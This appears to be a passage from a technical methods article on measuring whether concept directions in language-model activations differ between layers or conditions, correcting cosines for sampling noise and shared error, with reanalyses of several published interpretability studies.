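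The shared-error formula also fits the size of the excess. Dividing by the reference gives 1.08 for Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, where both directions are reliable, and 1.78 for Yoruba in the 12B model, where neither is. If back-translation left the target unchanged, error correlations between about 0.2 and 0.5 would explain all eight rows. If it changed the target, the correlations would have to be higher. Estimating the native direction from one half of the topics and the back-translated direction from the other half would remove the shared error.

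Machine translation from English gave the opposite result, with cosines below the reference in 14 of the 15 combinations. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the difference between 0.82 and 0.58 has an interval of 0.04 to 0.45, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of it. The two versions cover the same topics, which would tend to raise the cosine and make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

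The correction also changes the comparison between human and machine translation. The median cosine with native text was 0.34 for human translation and 0.40 for machine translation, but dividing each cosine by its reference gives a median of about 0.75 for both. The human translations also had the lowest split-half agreement of the four versions in 14 of the 15 combinations. Their lower raw median could therefore come entirely from noisier estimates, rather than from human translators changing the direction more. The individual intervals are too wide, however, to show that the two kinds of translation are equal.

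### Emotion directions from different speakers

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) studies emotion in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kuli played recordings of ten speakers through the model and computed a direction for each of four emotions as the mean activation on clips of that emotion minus the mean on neutral clips. The paper compares pairs of these directions at layer 24 in two ways, first using all ten speakers for every direction, then using separate groups of five speakers for the two directions in each pair.

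Cosines between different emotions were about a third lower when the two directions came from separate speakers. Kuli attributes the difference to speaker identity, since directions from the same voices share the traits of those voices. Such directions also share the neutral recordings.

Some of the drop must come from sample size, however, because each direction in the second comparison came from half as many speakers. The directions for happy speech from the two groups had a cosine of only 0.60 with each other, and those for angry speech had a cosine of 0.65. At that level of agreement, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that halving the number of speakers would lower a cosine by 18% to 20% even if no error were shared. Smaller samples could therefore account for more than half of the drop. Comparing two emotions within the same group of five speakers would have separated the effect of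 sample size from that of shared error.

The comparison across groups still supports Kuli's main conclusion that the model represents some emotions in nearly the same direction. The cosine between anger and surprise across groups was 0.60, close to the cosine of either emotion with itself. Correcting for those self-cosines raises it to between roughly 0.92 and 0.96. By contrast, the cosine of sadness with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

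Two emotions can be distinguishable in the model's activations even when the corrected cosine between their directions is this high. A cosine of 0.94 is an angle of 20°, and a classifier at the same layer distinguished angry from surprised clips with 88% accuracy on speakers who were not in its training data. The two directions are similar mainly because both point away from neutral speech.

### Corrected values above 1 and undefined results

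A corrected cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine cannot. Vicidomini treats such a value as a sign that the assumptions are wrong. Possible reasons include shared error, a mismatch in sample size, and chance. If the targets are identical and the method is unbiased, about half of all corrected values will be above 1 by chance. A single value of 1.02 may therefore mean little, but 15 out of 15 values above 1 need an explanation.

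Setting these values to exactly 1 hides the warning and biases an average downwards. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) clips values this way when it corrects correlations between questionnaire scores. When it corrects 16 short subscales instead of seven longer scales, its result also changes with the lowest reliability it accepts.

Low reliability makes the correction unstable because the denominator is close to zero. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, with activations averaged over tokens, the human translations had a split-half agreement of 0.009. The cosine with the native direction was 0.14 and the reference was 0.09, so the corrected value would be 1.57. In the E4B model, the agreement was −0.05, so the reference is undefined. The cross-half cosine is also undefined when û₁·û₂ or v̂₁·v̂₂ is negative.

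A researcher can set a minimum reliability in advance. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* calls an effect unresolvable if its split-half reliability is below 0.3, and does not treat a small correlation for such an effect as evidence of no association. The threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it beforehand prevents the researcher from keeping only the corrected values that look plausible.

### Corrections do not change the target

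Correcting for attenuation cannot remove a difference that would remain with unlimited data. In the earlier ridge LDA example, a difference in scale between the layers lowered the cosine between the targets to 0.85, so correcting for noise would only bring the estimate closer to 0.85.

When the directions are fitted with a penalty, the cross-half cosine estimates the cosine between the average directions from half-samples, which can differ slightly from those for the full sample. None of the corrections removes the effect of a consistent difference in message length between the classes.

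### Does a corrected cosine overstate certainty?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to correct for attenuation. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1999 that researchers should correct all their measures, while Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in 2002 for fitting a full statistical model instead. Personality Project cites both arguments and says the two approaches lead to almost the same conclusion.

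A corrected cosine can be mistaken for a measured one, although no two vectors in the study have that cosine. The correction scales up the uncertainty in the observed cosine, and the estimated reliabilities add more. Moss notes that the most widely used intervals for corrected correlations treat the reliabilities as known exactly. These intervals work fairly well in large samples, but samples of contrast pairs are often small.

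In the comparison of native and machine-translated Yoruba in Gemma 4 12B, the observed cosine is 0.29 and the reference is 0.44, so the corrected cosine is 0.66. Treating the reference as exact gives a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.83. Including the reference's uncertainty, estimated from the published intervals, widens this to about 0.41 to 0.91. Moss suggests combining the sampling errors of the correlation and the two reliabilities, assuming that the three estimates are independent. For concept directions, these estimates usually come from the same prompts, so applying the jackknife to the whole corrected cosine is safer.

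But reading an uncorrected cosine as the cosine between the targets also assumes that both reliabilities are 1 or that shared error happens to offset the attenuation. Reporting the observed cosine, the ceiling and an interval for the corrected value lets readers see how much of the result comes from the correction. Vicidomini always gives the corrected value next to the raw one. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* only compares its cosine with the split-half values and does not divide, which avoids magnifying the noise but does not estimate the true cosine. If the directions share prompts, the report should also include the cross-half cosine, because the ceiling alone does not measure their shared error.

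## Deciding whether a direction differs between layers

A researcher has to rule out sampling noise, shared error and an accidental change of estimator before attributing a low cosine between layers to the model. The steps below do this, mostly with the half-sample directions from the reliability measurement. Curves of cosines across many layers need extra care, because noise alone can make a concept seem to form gradually or rotate steadily.

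### The steps

1. Fix the estimator, the scaling and the layers to compare. For a ridge LDA direction, set the penalty to the same multiple of the average variance at every layer.
2. Choose the sampling unit and divide the units into halves, using the same division at every layer.
3. Measure the split-half agreement at each of the two layers, r_u and r_v.
4. Compute the cosine between the first layer's direction from one half and the second layer's direction from the other half. Keep its sign, and average over both pairings of the halves and over many divisions.
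5. Divide this average by √(r_u r_v) to get the corrected cosine.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with one unit left out at a time, and use the jackknife to get an interval.
7. Compare the interval with 1, or with a margin set in advance.

Step 5 needs no Spearman–Brown correction. If the halves are noisy, it is better to average the inner products and then divide once.

The choice of layers in step 1 matters because a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and the lowest of 496 noisy cosines will usually be lower than the true cosine for that pair. A researcher who wants to find the pair with the largest change can search on some of the units and test that pair on the rest.

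Testing whether the cosine is below a chosen margin is usually more useful than testing whether it is below 1. Nearly every layer adds some difference between the classes, so the true cosine is rarely 1, and a large enough sample would detect a change too small to matter. The margin should depend on how the researcher will use the direction. If the target directions at layers 10 and 20 have a cosine of 0.90, steering layer 20 with the layer-10 target puts 90% of the vector's length along the layer-20 target. A researcher who can accept that loss could set the margin at 0.90, an angle of 26°.

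| 95% interval for the corrected cosine | Verdict with a margin of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0.90 | The directions differ by more than the margin |
| Entirely above 0.90 | The directions are the same to within the margin |
| Contains 0.90 | Undecided |
| Undefined, or reliability below a preset minimum | Undecided |

An interval from 0.92 to 0.96 would show a real difference between the layers, but one smaller than the margin.

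A low ceiling makes an undecided result likely, because dividing by the ceiling also widens the interval. Suppose the measured cosine has a standard error of 0.04 and the corrected value is 0.80. With a ceiling of 0.9, the interval is about 0.71 to 0.89, so the directions differ by more than the margin. With a ceiling of 0.3, it is 0.54 to 1.06, even before allowing for uncertainty in the ceiling. The second result is no evidence that the direction changed or that it stayed the same, and only more data could show which is true.

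### Reliability that rises with depth

Suppose a target points the same way at every layer but grows longer with depth. As in the two-layer example, each of 4,096 coordinates has a within-class variance of 1, and the researcher uses a separate set of 100 prompts per class for each layer.

| Layer | Target length | Reliability | Expected cosine with previous row | Expected cosine with layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
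| 4 | 3 | 0.10 | – | 0.30 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.87 | – |

Only the length of the target changed between layers, and every corrected cosine would be close to 1. From a plot of these uncorrected cosines, a reader could wrongly conclude that the concept has no stable direction in the early layers, develops one in the middle layers, and becomes stable near layer 16.

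Plotting reliability next to the cosines would reveal the problem. Repeating the analysis with half the prompts would also reveal it, because the expected cosine between layers 4 and 20 would fall from 0.30 to 0.21. If both directions were reliable and the angle between their targets were real, halving the prompts would hardly change the cosine.

### Shared error that fades with distance

Most researchers use the same prompts at every layer. Suppose the labels have nothing to do with the activations, so the target has zero length and each estimated direction is pure error. By chance, the positive prompts may contain more questions than the negative ones. The activations at layer 11 contain nearly everything in those at layer 10, so this imbalance causes almost the same error at both layers. By layer 26, the model has added and removed a lot of content, so the error there has less in common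 with the error at layer 10.

The expected cosine between two such directions is the error correlation q, which usually falls as the layers get farther apart. The table assumes that q shrinks by 10% with each layer. In the last column, the target is identical at every layer and has a reliability of 0.30.

| Layers apart | Cosine with no concept signal | Cosine with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
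| 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Both columns look like smooth rotation, but the first has no concept direction and the second has one that is the same at every layer. With a fixed direction, the cosine would eventually level off at the reliability, 0.30. Corrected cross-half cosines avoid this false appearance of rotation because the errors in the two estimates come from different prompts. For the fixed direction, the cross-half cosines would average about 0.18 at every distance, and dividing by the split-half agreement would raise them to about 1. With no signal, the corrected values would be undefined or very unstable.

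Comparing the cosines with those between random vectors would not reveal the problem. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.43 between directions eight layers apart would look like overwhelming evidence of a shared concept.

### Flipping labels within pairs

With contrast pairs, a researcher can measure how much similarity the prompts alone produce:

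1. Compute the difference between the two activations in each pair, at every layer.
2. Choose half of the pairs at random and reverse the sign of their differences, which swaps their labels.
3. Average the differences at each layer, with the same pairs flipped at every layer.
4. Compute the cosines between layers, then repeat with new random choices and average the results.

Using the same flips in every layer preserves the error that the layers share. If each layer had its own flips, the errors would be independent and the cosines between layers would average about zero, hiding the effect of the shared error. Flipping exactly half of the pairs cancels any difference common to all of them, including the concept. Tossing a separate coin for each of 250 pairs would typically leave about 6% of the concept difference. If several pairs share a topic, the researcher should flip them together.

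This check takes almost no extra work because the flipped directions can be computed from the splits already used to measure reliability. Flipping one half of the pairs gives (û₁ − û₂)/2, where û₁ and û₂ are the directions from the two halves. The flipped direction's expected squared length is the noise term T, and its cosine between layers estimates q.

If the original cosines follow the same curve as the flipped ones and split-half agreement is near zero, the data contain no detectable concept direction, so they cannot show that one rotates between layers. If the directions are reliable, the flipped curve matters little, because shared error can add only a small amount to the cosine. For example, it can add at most 0.02 when reliability is 0.98 at both layers.

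A clear gap between the original and flipped results shows that the classes differ, but the difference may not be the intended concept.

### Geometric Evolution Maps

Henry studied how directions change within concept allocation zones. Each zone is a range of layers around one peak in the separation between the classes, usually starting and ending near the low points on either side. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry compared the directions at the first and last layers of each zone. The average absolute cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept were below 0.5. Each direction came from 250 contrast pairs (249 for one concept), with the same pairs at every layer.

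Henry also measured reliability, but only at the peak layer of eight models. Split-half agreement averaged 0.970 in seven of them, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.985 when all the pairs are used. In the eighth, gemma-2-2b, it was 0.760, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.86. Henry concludes that the rotation is real, but cautions that directions are probably noisier at the first layer of a zone than at the peak.

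The same concern applies to a zone's last layer. Most zone boundaries lie where separation is low, so the comparison tends to use the least reliable directions in the zone. The exception is the deepest zone, which always ends at the model's final layer.

The table shows how unreliable the first layer would have to be to change the conclusion, assuming that the last layer has a reliability of 0.985 and that errors are independent. The separations are based on the assumption that the pairs share the same fraction of their variance at both layers.

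| Reliability at first layer | Split-half agreement | Separation relative to the peak | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 54% | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 12% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 7% | 0.57 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 4% | 1.00 |

Noise could explain the whole difference only if separation at the first layer were as low as about 4% of its peak value, or about 8% at each end of the zone if both ends were equally unreliable. Error shared between layers makes this even less likely, because it would normally raise the cosine. Noise may explain some of the low average, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

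Henry's existing measurements could narrow this down. The separation score S is the length of the difference of means divided by the square root of the total within-class variance. For n unpaired prompts per class, reliability is 1/(1 + 2/(nS²)), where S² is the observed value minus 2/n to correct for noise. With n = 250, a corrected S of 0.09 gives a reliability of 0.5, and 0.39 gives 0.95. Pairing should make the actual reliabilities higher, so the separation curves that define the zones could give a conservative estimate for every layer.

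Individual results are less certain than the average. The cosine was below 0.1 in 15.4% of the combinations, which could mean that the direction turned by almost 90° or that the first layer had almost no class difference to measure. For gemma-2-2b, Henry cites a companion study that split the pairs in half. Classifiers trained on one half had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other, but directions from the two halves had cosines of only 0.62 to 0.90. Henry considers 250 pairs too few for this model family.

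The figure of 0.285 also depends on how Henry divided the layers into zones. Longer zones tended to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53). Henry averaged the zones within each combination first, and giving every zone equal weight instead would raise the mean to 0.342. The zone boundaries moved to later layers when Henry increased the sample from a pilot to 250 pairs, so the number of prompts matters too.

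Even a real cosine of 0.285 does not mean that the model replaced one direction with another. If later layers add a class difference perpendicular to the first one, the original difference remains in the residual stream. The cosine would be 0.285 once the total difference was 3.5 times as long as the original. A researcher can test this by computing

û₁·v̂₂ / (û₁·û₂),

where the subscripts again refer to separate halves of the data. The result estimates how much of the original difference remains. It is about 1 if the difference is unchanged, and about 0 if the model has erased it. To judge whether a layer-10 direction would still work as a classifier at layer 20, this number can be more useful than the cosine.

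### Risk-taking directions

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares nine ways of computing a risk-taking direction in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Most of the directions are differences of means at the final token of the prompt. These are rescaled to length 1 at each layer, which discards the length needed to calculate reliability from the vectors.

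The study compares these directions with one another within each layer. Layer depth explains 4.5% of the variation in the cosines, while the kinds of direction being compared explain 60%. This does not show whether the directions rotate between layers, because two directions can both rotate and keep the same angle between them.

Comparing each direction with itself at other layers would test whether it rotates. For example, the cosine might be about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to zero between layers eight apart, while one of the directions keeps a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

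Independent sampling error would not explain why the cosine declines with distance between layers. If the true direction were the same at every layer, a cosine of 0.5 between estimates two layers apart would imply a reliability of about 0.5. The cosine between estimates eight layers apart would then also be about 0.5, unless the estimates at some layers were much less reliable than at others.

Shared error could produce the decline even without a concept signal. If the error correlation were 0.71 between neighboring layers and fell by the same factor with each further layer, the cosine would be 0.5 at two layers apart and 0.06 at eight. But the errors would have to change very quickly. If layers only added independent content, the total variance would have to double at every layer, growing 256-fold over eight layers. Layers can also remove content, so the variance could grow less, but the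 errors would still have to change just as fast.

Label flips would measure the actual rate. If flipped directions two layers apart had a cosine of 0.9, shared error would be raising the observed cosine, so the cosine between the targets would have to be below 0.5, assuming the two layers were equally reliable. If the flipped directions had a cosine of 0.5, noise could explain the whole result.

In this hypothetical case, the one direction that persisted would show that the model does not change its coordinates so completely that every direction is lost within eight layers. That direction could have a fixed target and a reliability of 0.4 to 0.5, so that the cosine levels off at the same value. It could also be more reliable, with a target that turns by about 60° and then stops turning, or it could reflect a chance feature of its prompts that persists across layers.

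The study's steering results make it unlikely that its directions are pure noise. Directions from the models' own choices changed risky behavior in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation for random directions. Directions from personality descriptions changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations. But the researchers steered a band of middle layers together, so an effect does not show that each layer's direction is reliable. Their random vectors also have the same expected variance in every coordinate, while sampling error is larger where the activations vary more, so directions from flipped labels would be a stricter control.

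Settling whether the directions rotate would take split-half agreement at each layer, to show whether the directions are reliable enough to compare, and corrected cross-half cosines between layers, to show how far their targets turn. Neither the steering results nor cosines with the hypothetical pattern above would be enough.

### A test on quantized models

Varshney's comparison of full-precision and quantized models shows how to use split-half agreement to detect a change. It covers 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the same 89 prompts per class in every version.

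| Copy | Cosine with full-precision direction | Split-half agreement in the copy | Varshney's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Direction rotated |

Varshney counts a direction as rotated if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the split-half agreement. In the 4-bit copy, the standard deviation across 200 splits was 0.0052, which puts the threshold at 0.970.

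Quantization could make a direction noisier without rotating it, which would lower the cosine between the full-precision and quantized directions. The extra noise would also lower split-half agreement within the quantized copy, so measuring that agreement helps to separate noise from rotation. On the same splits, agreement was 0.9825 in the full-precision model and 0.9803 in the 4-bit copy, so extra noise explains little of the cosine's drop to 0.9647.

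The comparison is conservative because the two directions share most of their error, so an unchanged direction would give a cosine well above the split-half value. The halves are also smaller than the full sample, which lowers the split-half cosine. Two independent full samples from the 4-bit copy would have an expected cosine of about 0.990. Correcting the observed cosine gives 0.964 to 0.974, depending on how much error the directions share, which means the target turned by about 13° to 15°.

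However, the rule misses small changes. In the 4-bit copy, it could not detect a drop of less than about 0.01 from the split-half value. Varshney therefore does not claim that the 8-bit direction is unchanged, which would require a test against a margin set in advance.

The same rule can be used between layers, but it becomes very weak when reliability is low. Suppose split-half agreement is 0.30 at both layers and the errors are correlated at 0.8. Even if the targets were perpendicular, the expected cosine between the full-sample directions would be 0.43, which is above the split-half value, so the rule would detect no change. The corrected cross-half cosine would average about 0, given enough data.

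Varshney also applied the method to a published cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions in the original and compressed versions of Llama-2-7B. Chhabra and Khalili, who reported that figure, did not give the number of prompts behind it. Varshney estimates a split-half agreement of 0.958 or 0.984 with 100 prompts per class, and 0.996 or 0.998 with 1,024, depending on how separation changes with model width. Without the sample size, readers cannot tell whether 0.996 is higher or lower than the split-half agreement.

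### Ceilings in comparisons between conditions

Some researchers report a ceiling when they compare two conditions instead of two layers. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents use facts stored from earlier conversations. In a group of late-layer features in Qwen-3 8B, they computed one direction from the difference between prompts with and without a stored memory, and another from prompts that gave the same facts as ordinary context. The two directions had a cosine of 0.736, below the split-half bound of 0.942.

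Dividing 0.736 by the bound of 0.942 gives 0.78, an angle of 39°. If 0.942 is the agreement between half-samples and 0.736 comes from full samples, the Spearman–Brown correction changes the result to 0.76, or 41°. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The prompts contained the same questions and facts, so shared error may also have raised the cosine and hidden some of the difference.

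*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports such a comparison at every layer. The prompts told a model how costly a missed case of diabetes was relative to a false alarm. The researchers measured how activations changed when a missed case went from 2 to 20 times as costly as a false alarm, and when a false alarm went from 2 to 20 times as costly as a missed case. If the model represented these as opposite changes, the cosine between the two changes in activations would be near −1.

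In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine was instead close to the study's ceiling for the first 30 layers, then fell to about 0.8. Independent noise cannot turn a cosine of −1 into 0.8, because it only pulls the value towards zero. Shared error from using the same 768 patients could raise the cosine that far only if the directions were unreliable. The main finding, that the model responds similarly to both changes, is therefore fairly secure. The fall to 0.8 could also come from less reliable directions in the later layers, so it is evidence of a growing difference only where the ceiling at the same layer stays well above 0.8.
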